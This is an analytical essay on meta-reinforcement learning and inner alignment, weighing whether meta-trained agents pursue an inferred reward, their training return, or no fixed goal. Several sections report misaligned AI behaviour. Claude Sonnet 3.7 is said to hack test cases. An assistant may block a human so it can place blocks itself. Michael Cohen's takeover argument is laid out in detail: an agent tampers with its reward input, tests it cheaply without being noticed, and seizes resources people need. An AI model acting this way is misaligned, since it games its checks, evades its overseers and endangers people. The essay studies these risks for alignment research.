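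*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this setting unsupervised meta-testing and reports that many methods for it remove rewards from the inner loop entirely. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a practical case, in which robots must adapt to new conditions when a faulty sensor has made the reward signal unavailable or unreliable.

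Leike's toy example is a bandit whose arms return a list of numbers o instead of a reward. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where the function f is the same in every task. Pulling an arm shows the network o but not r, so to choose well it must have learned an approximation of f during training. Leike concludes that the network will do well only if it represents the training-time reward function, probably in a form that is hard for people to inspect.

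The network only needs to rank the arms as f does on the observations that occur in training. Suppose each arm always returns the same number, this number lies between 0 and 1 in training, and f(o) = o². A network that chooses the arm with the largest number will always choose the best arm in training. If one arm later returns −2 and another returns 1, their rewards are 4 and 1, but the network will choose the second arm. It will still explore the arms as competently as before and settle on the one with the largest number.

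Leike would call this network inner misaligned, meaning that the reward function it implicitly represents does not match the desired reward function for the task it faces at test time. Hubinger and colleagues would instead compare the learned objective with the outer return. A learner is well aligned in Leike's sense if it pursues the right reward in each task.

The bandit example fits the view imperfectly because f never varies. The latent task determines which observations each arm gives, and the network infers this from its history. Training has built f into the weights, so the network does not infer it, and nothing that happens during a trial can correct a mistake in f.

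In another of Leike's examples, a language model learns to play new board games from written rules and has to infer from them what counts as winning. If people describe a game in an unfamiliar way, such as in another language, the model may misunderstand the goal, and it will then lose even if it plans well. Leike also cites an experiment in which a maze agent trained to collect yellow gems later preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

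The learner itself could also cause the change in tasks, and so cause its own misalignment. Leike imagines that the board-game model uses toxic language, which drives some users away. The users who stay prefer other games, whose winning conditions the model misunderstands.

Leike proposes retraining the network on the new tasks, using a reward function that people trust for those tasks. Developers would need to evaluate the network's behavior reliably, detect when the tasks have changed and, if mistakes would be serious, keep the network from taking dangerous actions until retraining is complete. In Leike's view, this reduces inner alignment to the problem of specifying a good reward, which developers have to solve anyway.

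The reduction is sound for mistakes that someone notices in time. But a network may misjudge its goal on the first unfamiliar task, before anyone has detected a change, and retraining works only as well as the reward it uses. Leike warns that if the reward comes from an outdated model of human judgments, the agent will learn to exploit that model's errors. His later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, mentions the tendency of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, to hack test cases. Engineers can easily compute a reward from passing tests but should not fully trust it, and retraining on it could reinforce the hacking.

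A more optimistic argument is based on selection. The outer algorithm kept the inner learner because it was good at the outer task, so its objective should be a specialized version of the training objective. If that version stops working when circumstances change, continued training will correct it. The first half of this argument is persuasive for the training tasks, since an unrelated objective would usually have scored badly there. The second half holds only if the weights can still change. In the RL² experiments they were frozen at test time, so the only correction came from the inner learner. Even with continued training, correction may be slow if a lot of learned behavior depends on the old objective.

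### Assistants that infer a partner's goal

The clearest examples of learners that act on an inferred reward are artificial assistants. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two networks together, a principal and an assistant, on a small grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal was told which kind to collect. Both networks earned a point for each correct object that either collected and lost a point for each wrong one. They received no rewards until the task was over, so the assistant could infer the goal only from the principal's behavior.

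The pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal working alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both knew the goal. An assistant whose network had no memory never collected anything. When the researchers penalized the pair for each of the principal's moves, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In some games it inferred the goal from the fact that the principal stood still.

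The assistants also learned to look for evidence of the goal. If they could see only neighboring cells, they followed the principal until one of its moves revealed the goal. In another version, the assistant was given the goal in half the tasks, so the principal gained little by revealing it unprompted. An assistant that had not been given the goal would step into the principal's view, and the principal would move towards the object only if it was an object to collect. The agents learned this exchange of question and answer because information about the goal raised the return.

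Ten people then took the principal's place, averaging 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 without one. In 12% of the games, the assistant misread the person and collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the other games, the pairs scored 4.7, about as well as two trained networks. The assistants' skill at collecting objects therefore carried over to human partners more reliably than their ability to infer the goal. The researchers attribute the misreadings to habits that the two networks developed together in training, which people did not share.

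The same researchers describe a similar system in *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019). *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021) trained a helper to change the environment so that other agents could reach their goals faster, and rewarded it when they succeeded. The helper developed abilities similar to inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behavior), although it had no such method built in.

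These tasks had only a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant cannot see the plan of the house, but one output of its network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, and another predicts the human's next actions. During training, a search procedure uses both predictions to choose actions by simulating their results. This comes close to a literal version of the view, because the system estimates the reward rule from the history and plans to earn reward under that estimate.

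With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Assistants trained on the same problem with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm built only 0% to 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks they placed were wrong and reduced their reward, so they learned to build almost nothing.

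Pursuing an inferred reward can also make an assistant hard to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so it expects a side block every time if the first shape is the goal and half the time if the second is. If b is the robot's prior probability for the person's actual goal, then after a side block its posterior probability is

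2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. A block on top would be even stronger evidence for the wrong shape. Whenever the robot initially assigns a probability above two thirds to the wrong goal, the person has no move that will stop it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it, which lets a single side block settle the question. Both robots choose the action with the highest value averaged over their posterior, and differ only in how they infer that posterior from the person's moves. A meta-trained assistant gets its prior from its training tasks, so if it learned from partners who acted as if they were alone, users with unusual goals could face the same difficulty.

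Agreeing on signals in advance also helps in theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistants whose human partner has a private objective that keeps changing. It gives both partners learning procedures whose total shortfall over T rounds, measured against about 63% of the best score, grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the partners share from the start a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's policies, the shortfall grows only as about √T.

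### Representing a reward rule and caring about it

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that the learner pursues the reward it infers. A chess commentator may know which moves would help White without wanting White to win. Similarly, a network might represent the reward rule because this helps it predict what comes next, without using the rule to guide its actions. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* treats getting an AI to care about an objective as a separate step from writing that objective into the training loss.

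The Minecraft experiments support the distinction. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a network only to predict the actions of a simulated human builder, without showing it the plan of the house. They argue that such a model learns representations of the structure of human goals. As an assistant, however, it built only 2.3% of the house, compared with 26% for the assistant trained on the shared reward. The predictor may also have represented the goals less well, since the other network was trained directly to predict them. Zintgraf and colleagues separate the two abilities by design. One part of their system learns to summarize the history in a way that predicts observations and rewards, and another learns from the return how to act on that summary. The part that turns the summary into predicted rewards is not used at test time.

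The objection shows that representing a reward rule is not enough for pursuing it. It is weaker against a network that training has selected for its return, because if such a network inferred the rule and ignored it, it would score badly and the outer algorithm would change its weights. The commentator is under no such pressure. If caring about a reward rule just means reliably choosing actions that earn more under it, then a fully trained learner cares about the rule it infers, at least on the training tasks. The assistant in Woodward and colleagues' games with humans fits this description even where it failed, since it consistently went on collecting the wrong objects. But it could not see that it was losing points, so a learner whose only goal was the outer return would have made the same mistake.

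Behavior cannot show whether a learner cares about the rule it infers, if caring means running an internal search that uses that rule as its criterion. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off their assistant's search at test time and let the network choose actions directly. The assistant built 27.3% of the house without the search, compared with 27.0% with it. Training had evidently compressed the results of planning into the network, which could act as if it were planning for the inferred goal without running that search.

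The view also has difficulty with a change that Laidlaw and colleagues made to help the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, instead of for everything the pair built. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. An assistant needs to infer the plan of the house under either reward, but its reason to act on the plan is different. A defender of the view can reply that each assistant pursues its own reward, but neither assistant infers from its history whose blocks count. That rule is the same in every task, so it comes from training, like the function f in Leike's bandit.

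## The view that the learner pursues the return it was trained on

Laidlaw and colleagues changed their assistant's training score, which changed what it had reason to do, although the house it had to infer stayed the same. This suggests another account of the learner's goal. On the return view, the learner tries to maximize the total reward over the trial, because meta-training scored it on that total, and it infers the current task only as a means to that end. On the inferred-reward view of the previous section, the goal is the task's own reward rule. The outer return is an average over many tasks, but a learner can affect only the trial it is in, so the return view concerns that trial's total.

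### The argument from selection

The outer algorithm scores a network only on its total reward, so a network that earned the same total without identifying the task would score just as well as one that identified it.

The mathematics can also be written in a way that suits this view. Ortega and colleagues define the value of an action without mentioning a hidden task:

Q(a | h) = E[r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T | h, a]

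The average covers everything that could follow history h and action a in training, whichever task produced it. Rewards after step T, the end of the trial, count as zero. The posterior over tasks appears only when someone expands the formula to calculate the average. A defender of the return view can therefore say that the sum of rewards is the goal and that beliefs about the task are part of the calculation.

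Another argument for this view is that the weights cannot store the current reward rule, because it changes from trial to trial, but earning reward is useful in every trial. Alex Turner, the view's best-known critic, partly agrees in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He accepts that training on a broad range of tasks may reinforce thinking about reward in general, since each task reinforces its own skills only in narrow circumstances. But he adds that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

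Michael Cohen, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning, gives an example very close to RL² in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. An agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays finding out what produces reward. Cohen asked his opponents how else they would describe competent play at that stage, other than as testing ideas about where reward comes from. They answered that people have prior expectations about what counts as success in a game and update them. Cohen replied that if the score measures success, then finding out what causes success and doing it is the same as deliberately optimizing reward.

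The example shows that a good player must attend to the score. But a player who wants to win the game, and treats the score as evidence of how to win, also attends to it.

### Turner's objection and Gwern's reply

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning usually produces such agents. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to the can, and those were about trash. If the robot later works out that the button drives its training, it still has no reason to seize the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash in the can.

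Turner also denies that selecting for reward must produce an agent that pursues reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it in training, as in the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues. In his view, theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy do not show otherwise, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. This last point has less force for a two-armed bandit, because the agent can try both arms in two pulls.

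In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor pursuing reward over time. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that an agent may come to want task completion early on and then avoid experiences that would change this goal. Christiano thought this could protect the goal only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. As an example of a mismatch, Lukas Finnveden said that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that a slight advantage in reward need not be decisive, because regularization, for instance, can favor a policy that scores a little lower.

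In September 2023 Turner restricted his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods make actions more likely if high reward followed them, without learning a model of the environment. Meta-learning still falls within this scope, because both of the original RL² groups used policy gradient methods in their outer loops.

The writer Gwern replied that Turner's claim fails even in this restricted setting because of meta-learning. A plain network with no memory and no inputs, trained with REINFORCE on a bandit whose left arm is better, learns to pull left. If training stops and the arms are swapped, it keeps pulling left indefinitely. Further training corrects this only slowly, because the algorithm first has to undo what it taught. After the same swap, a trained recurrent network that receives its past rewards pulls the old arm a few more times, gets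 no reward and changes to the other arm, all with frozen weights. The outer algorithm has no model of a bandit, but it has produced an inner learner that acts as if it had one and used it to earn reward. Gwern adds that if an input revealed which arm was good, the recurrent network could learn to change arms without a failed pull.

The size of "a few more times" depends on the prior. Let the good arm pay 1 with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2. The learner knows which arm was good, and there is a 5% chance that the arms have just swapped. A failed pull on the old arm has probability 0.8 if they have swapped and 0.2 if they have not, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. After k failures in a row,

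odds of a swap = (prior odds of a swap) × 4^k

| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap, prior 5% | Probability of a swap, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 46% | 14% |
| 3 | 77% | 39% |
| 4 | 93% | 72% |

Both arms are equally informative here, so the learner gains nothing by testing the less promising one. It should change arms as soon as a swap is more likely than not, which takes three failures with the 5% prior and four with the 1% prior. Gwern's illustration has five failures, which at these payout rates would fit a prior between about 0.1% and 0.4%.

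But the recurrent network needs a prior above zero on swaps, so meta-training must have included swaps or something like them. If the left arm had been the good one in every training trial, the recurrent network would have had no more reason to switch than the plain network did.

Gwern's example is good evidence against the claim that policy gradients can produce only fixed habits. It does not apply Turner's test, because earning the payment and doing the task are the same thing on a bandit. The inferred-reward view predicts the switch as well as the return view does. A simple rule can also produce the behavior. A payment multiplies the odds of a swap by 1/4 and so cancels one failure, so the rule "change arms once failures outnumber payments by three" reproduces the Bayesian choice in the 5% case. Gwern similarly observes that once the learned algorithm has solved the bandit, a short rule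 about recent rewards can replace it and use a fraction of the computation.

Gwern and Turner both appeal to evolution. Gwern points out that evolution cannot plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Turner points out that those people do not plan to maximize their genetic fitness. Both are right, so a simple outer process can create planners whose goals differ from what it selected for.

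### Why the two views agree in training

The return view and the inferred-reward view prescribe the same actions in ordinary meta-training. Let G be the total reward from now until the end of the trial. A learner that pursues the return picks the action with the highest value of

E[G | h, a]

A learner that pursues the inferred reward works out the expected total under each possible task and weights the results by its posterior:

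Σ P(θ | h) · E[G | θ, h, a], with the sum running over all tasks θ

The law of iterated expectation says that one can compute an average by averaging within groups first and then across them. If the groups are the tasks, this gives

E[G | h, a] = Σ P(θ | h, a) · E[G | θ, h, a], with the sum running over all tasks θ

The learner's choice of action is not evidence about the task, so P(θ | h, a) equals P(θ | h). The two scores are therefore equal for every action, and the two learners rank the actions in the same order.

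G also depends on the learner's later choices. At the last step of the trial there are none, so the scores agree. At the step before, the two learners' last choices will be the same or equal in value, so the scores agree again, and the argument can be repeated back to the first step. To maximize the average over all trials, the learner must also make the best choice after every history it reaches with positive probability, because otherwise a better choice after one of those histories would raise the average.

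The proof assumes that both learners have the same horizon, that they weight early and late rewards in the same way as each other, and that the outer return counts exactly the rewards given by the task's reward function. If any of these assumptions fails, the best action can differ between the views.

### Giving up reward in one episode for the next

Consider a trial with two episodes of one pull each. One arm always pays 0.5. The other is unknown: with probability 0.4 it always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0. For a single pull the sure arm is better, since the unknown arm is worth only 0.4. Over two pulls, a learner can try the unknown arm first and go back to the sure arm if it fails, which earns on average

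0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1

Pulling the sure arm twice earns 1.0. Exploring costs 0.1 of expected reward in the first episode and gains 0.2 in the second.

A learner that maximized only the reward in its current episode would choose the sure arm both times. Meta-training on the whole trial would select against it. With n pulls, the unknown arm is worth trying first if the chance that it is good exceeds 1/(n + 1), a threshold that falls from one third for two pulls to about 2% for 50.

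A defender of the inferred-reward view can reply that the learner pursues the task's reward over the whole trial, in which case the proof applies again. But the task's payout rule does not specify how many pulls to care about. The learner got that horizon from training, along with the relative weight of early and late rewards. If the second pull counts for 0.6 of the first, as in the default setting of Jiang and colleagues, exploring still has the higher expected return, 0.82 against 0.80. If it counts for less than half, the sure arm has the higher expected return, even though the arms' payouts are unchanged.

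Free episodes, which Beck and colleagues describe, separate the views even more clearly. If the first pull doesn't count towards the outer return and the unknown arm has only a 10% chance of being good, trying that arm first gives an expected outer return of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But the expected total payment over both pulls falls from 1.0 to 0.65. A learner that wanted to maximize the total payment would not explore, and training would select against it. The inferred-reward view can fit this case only if everything in the learner's objective except the payout rule comes from the outer return.

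### When the learner can alter its reward input

In ordinary meta-training, the reward set by the task's rule equals both the number at the network's reward input and the number the outer algorithm counts. Suppose the learner finds an action that changes the number at the input without changing the reward set by the rule. On the inferred-reward view, this action is useless because the input is evidence about the rule, and altering it only makes that evidence less reliable. On the return view, it is unclear whether the action is useful, since "the return" could mean the rewards set by the rule or the numbers received.

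Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would treat the reward numbers it receives as its goal and take control of them. They say that an agent that learns its goal from messages can never separate the message from what it refers to. A large reward may mean that something in the world pleased the sender, or that sending the reward was itself what mattered, and no observation can refute the second interpretation.

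Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which rules out the distal hypothesis.

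The full argument has six premises, which Cohen's essay states and defends:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the hypotheses is possible and cheap.
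5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four premises lead to the test with the paper. Cohen concludes from the last two that everyone would die. Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, anyone who might uncover the camera or switch off the computer threatens its future reward. Any further reduction in that risk raises its expected reward, so the agent would take over all the resources it could to protect the camera, including energy that people need to grow food.

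A small calculation shows how premises 2 to 4 work together. Suppose a learner has a reliable arm worth 0.8 per pull and n pulls left. Another action sets the reward input to 1 for that pull but earns no real payment. Let q be the probability that the number received is what counts. If the learner can try this action once and return to the arm if it learns nothing useful, the trial is worthwhile when

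q > 4 / (n + 4)

The threshold is 80% with one pull left, about 4% with 100 and about 0.4% with 1,000. As with the unknown arm, a long horizon makes an unlikely hypothesis worth testing. The calculation assumes that a failed test uses up only one pull. If people noticed the attempt and shut the learner down, the threshold would be much higher. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find tests that avoid this.

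Cohen also describes agents for which a premise fails. Premise 3 would probably fail for an agent that has only played chess, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games and records who won. A pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, need not satisfy premise 2. Confining an agent together with its human operator could make premise 5 fail.

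A short horizon weakens premise 4, because any test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. This matters for RL², where nothing after the end of the trial counts. In the interview, Cohen distinguishes how far ahead an agent cares from how much past experience it can learn from. An agent can learn from every earlier episode while caring only about reward in the current one. He warns that an agent limited to one hour may have longer if it can break the clock. The argument is about systems far more capable than an RL² bandit player, which satisfies hardly any of the premises because it can only pull arms.

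Turner's robot example suggests the reply that if an agent already cares about trash, it will leave the reward channel alone. In Cohen's terms, such an agent is certain of the distal hypothesis. He thinks a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be certain of it, because an agent that already models cameras and computers in detail needs little extra complexity to represent the proximal hypothesis.

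Human behavior is another reason to doubt this view, since people seem to learn from reward yet do not devote their lives to triggering it. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that appear before any relevant reward. He regards evolution as a slow optimizer that can test a trait only in real lives and has not had time to adapt human desires to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on such situations in advance by imagining them. This answer is reasonable for algorithms that run such tests, but standard RL² training uses only the tasks the designer supplies.

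One of Cohen's interviewers proposed teaching the agent the difference by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signaling that the resulting reward is not the real one. Cohen replied that if people sent this signal with a button, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which fits the new data equally well. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original proximal one, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could lead an agent to dismiss the proximal hypothesis.

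The weakest step, for a meta-trained network, comes before any of these replies. The test with the paper shows which number arrives at the input. An agent that wanted the world to be good could run the test, learn that the camera is easy to fool and keep its goal. Cohen's agent changes its plans because its algorithm takes the received reward to be the thing to maximize. Engineers can build a planner that way, but nobody builds the inner learner of an RL² network, and whether it treats its reward input as a goal or as evidence is the very point in dispute. (In the reward-free setting that Leike describes, there is no such input at test time, and language models raise complications of their own because they have read about reward before anyone trains them with it.)

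Designers could settle the question for particular cases by including training tasks in which the learner can alter its input. Training would select for altering it if the outer algorithm counted the altered numbers, and against altering it if the outer algorithm counted the real rewards. If no training task allows the learner to alter its input, learners that would do so get the same return in training as learners that would not.

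## The view that training fixes no goal outside the training tasks

The third view holds that high return in training does not determine which goal, if any, a network would pursue outside the training tasks. Whether it would tamper with its reward input is one example of this uncertainty. A particular trained network will still do something definite in a new situation, but no one can tell from its training score what that will be.

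### A bandit with a number and a light

Take a two-armed bandit with uniformly distributed payout probabilities and ten pulls per trial. After each pull the network receives the payoff twice, as a number (1 or 0) and as a light, which is on for 1 and off for 0. In training the two always agree. Here are three agents that could come out of it:

- The number agent counts the ones and zeros from each arm, works out a posterior and makes the pull with the highest expected total of numbers.
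- The light agent does the same calculation with the light, so it maximizes the expected count of lit lights.
- The table agent calculates no posterior and no expected total. It counts wins (a 1 with the light on) and losses (a 0 with the light off) on each arm, and looks up the next pull in a table with one row for each combination of the four counts. For ten pulls the table has 715 rows.

If the entries in the rows are correct and the agents break ties the same way, all three are Bayes-optimal and make the same pulls in every training trial.

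Now a technician reverses the wiring of the light and gives each agent the same nine pulls. The left arm returns four ones and a zero, and the right arm returns a one and three zeros. By the formula for uniform bandits, the number agent estimates 5/7 for the left arm and 1/3 for the right, so it pulls left. The light agent has seen the light on in one of five left pulls and three of four right pulls, so it estimates 2/7 and 2/3 and pulls right. The table agent's counts of wins and losses are all still zero because every observation was a mismatch, so it makes its usual first pull.

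Training cannot prefer one of these agents, because the outer return is a sum over complete histories:

J(π) = Σ P(h | π) · G(h), with the sum running over all complete histories h

G(h) is the total reward in history h. P(h | π) is the probability that the policy takes the actions in h, multiplied by the probability that the tasks produce the observations in h. For a history with a mismatch, the second factor is zero whatever the policy does, so no policy can reach it. Ortega and colleagues' caveat was about histories that the final policy never reaches but a different policy could have reached.

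The number of tied policies grows very quickly with the number of pulls. In a trial of two pulls, a policy has to specify the second pull for eight histories (two arms, two numbers and two states of the light). Four of these histories never occur, so the choice of arm in them doesn't affect the return, and 16 policies tie. With three pulls, 52 histories never occur, so about 4.5 quadrillion policies tie.

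Bayes' rule does not break the tie either. It divides by the probability of the history, which is zero here, so the posterior is undefined. The trick-coin learner had a milder problem. A run of flips from a coin of bias 0.8 was improbable in training but possible, so the rule still gave an answer.

One could repair the calculation by giving the two faults small prior probabilities, ε for a reversed light and δ for a reversed number. After a mismatch, the probability that the light is at fault is

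ε / (ε + δ)

Further pulls leave this figure unchanged, because under a uniform prior an arm that pays 80% of the time is exactly as likely as one that pays 20%. If ε is a thousand times larger than δ, the learner should trust the number almost completely, and if δ is a thousand times larger than ε, it should trust the light. Training in which neither fault occurs is compatible with any ratio of ε to δ, however small the two probabilities are.

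In every training trial, the total of the numbers equals the count of lit lights, so an outer algorithm that counted lights would have made the same changes to the weights. The fact that the outer algorithm adds up numbers therefore does not show that the number, rather than the light, is the right one to follow.

### Learning as evidence of search

The table agent represents no goal, but an observer who saw only the training trials could not tell it from the other two agents. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where following a few simple rules is enough to play perfectly, so training need not produce an optimizer.

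Researchers argued over this point after Adam Scholl posted notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air" in the recurrent networks his group had meta-trained. The networks adjusted how fast they learned while their weights were frozen, learning faster when a bandit's payouts became volatile. Scholl took this as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

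Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that basic theory predicts all of this. The best policy for a hidden bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds nearly optimal policies, so nobody should be surprised when it finds this one. Shah compared it to an agent that plays the video game Pong and looks at the ball before moving the paddle. We call it "learning" in the bandit only because researchers have long studied bandits with learning algorithms. Shah considered the result almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search. Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that it gave no evidence about the internal structure of the networks.

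Scholl answered that Wang and colleagues had run an experiment to distinguish habit from look-ahead planning, and that the results pointed to planning. He also found it hard to imagine a network that quickly finds maze exits without doing something one could reasonably call searching. Shah responded that if "search" is defined this broadly, any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment can make the claim more or less likely.

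Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that it might be enough to use a heuristic that 90% of the time chooses the option with the highest reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise chooses at random. Gwern objected that this heuristic is suboptimal and would need only a single unit to remember the winner, whereas the activity inside these networks seemed to track the sufficient statistics of the Bayesian solution. Sufficient statistics, such as the four counts in the example, summarize the history without losing anything relevant to the task.

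Gwern is right about that heuristic. With two arms, it keeps pulling the worse one about 5% of the time even after the evidence is overwhelming, so it would lose about three units of reward per 100 pulls if the arms yielded 0.8 and 0.2 per pull. But the table agent tracks the sufficient statistics too. Gwern also remarked that a fairly simple decision rule can take these statistics as input, and quoted a description of the process as "compiling" an optimal learning strategy offline. In that case, the outer algorithm does the optimizing and the network runs the result. The simulation test by Mikulik and colleagues compared memory states, so it supports Gwern's claim about the statistics but cannot show how a network turns them into a choice.

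Drawing on this exchange and an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguished mesa-search from mesa-control. He later defined both terms in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the standard sense, with an internal search. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards an objective by any means, which may be as simple as a thermostat's or a set of memorized moves. Every mesa-searcher is thus also a mesa-controller. Demski arranges the possibilities on a scale that starts with brute-force search, followed by search with shortcuts, iterative methods like Newton's, methods like calculus that compute an answer directly, decision trees, and finally lookup tables.

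Demski sees no need to draw a line on this scale, because he considers a controller and a searcher equally concerning if they are equally effective. When the researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the definition includes every highly competent policy, Demski added the requirement that a controller not be totally short-sighted.

Another of his distinctions, between systems that represent their objective explicitly and systems that do not, may be more useful for predicting behavior outside training. He argues that when a system has no such representation, one misaligned habit gives little reason to expect others that push in the same direction. The bandit agents fit this well. When the wiring is reversed, the light agent steers every choice towards lit lights, while the table agent just repeats its opening pull.

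### The case for learned planning

Lee Sharkey, who wrote Conjecture's essay on RL², accepts that adapting to a task is not the same as planning, but he thinks that meta-training pushes towards planning. His argument starts from the distribution over actions that he takes the network to be approximating:

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | θ, h) · P(θ | h), with the sum running over all tasks θ

P(a | θ, h) is the probability that a is the optimal action in task θ. There are far too many possible tasks to go through, so a capable network might use something like a planning algorithm. It would sample a few likely tasks, evaluate the consequences of different actions in each, and choose the action that works best across the sample.

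Taken literally, the formula does not describe Bayes-optimal play. In the earlier example with two reward rules and a safe action C, an agent following the formula would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.52. It would never choose C, which gives a reward of 0.7. The last of Sharkey's steps avoids this error by comparing how well actions do across the sampled tasks, as the formula for Q(a | h) requires, so correcting the formula does not undermine the argument.

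Sharkey acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that a network might learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once, without considering any task separately. The trick-coin learner could make predictions this way by matching proportions in the training data. Planning has the advantage of needing less storage than a table of answers. The table for the bandit grows from 715 rows for ten pulls to about 4.4 million for 100, while the program that calculates the answer hardly grows at all. A large and varied enough task family will have more answers than a network can memorize, although there are many kinds of compact computation between a table and a planner.

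### Planning found inside trained agents

In 2023, the evidence for learned planning was behavioral, and Sharkey asked for someone to look inside the agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with no built-in model of the game. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's memory whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

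To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes and wrote the long route into the agent's memory. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Redirecting the path of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts.

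In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the algorithm in a network of the same type. Certain channels of its memory hold the planned moves. The weights extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one or a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the contents of the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

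Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, which is strong evidence against the view that training produces only habits. But another of their findings supports the view that return does not fix the goal. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the agent does prefer short paths, but the activations that select its plan do not encode path length. The agent chooses short paths because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. So even a network that plans, and whose behavior fits the return, may be using an internal criterion that leaves out part of the return.

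The Sokoban agent also sees the whole board, and its reward rule never changes, so it has no rule to infer. Its memory is laid out like the board, which may make path-finding unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

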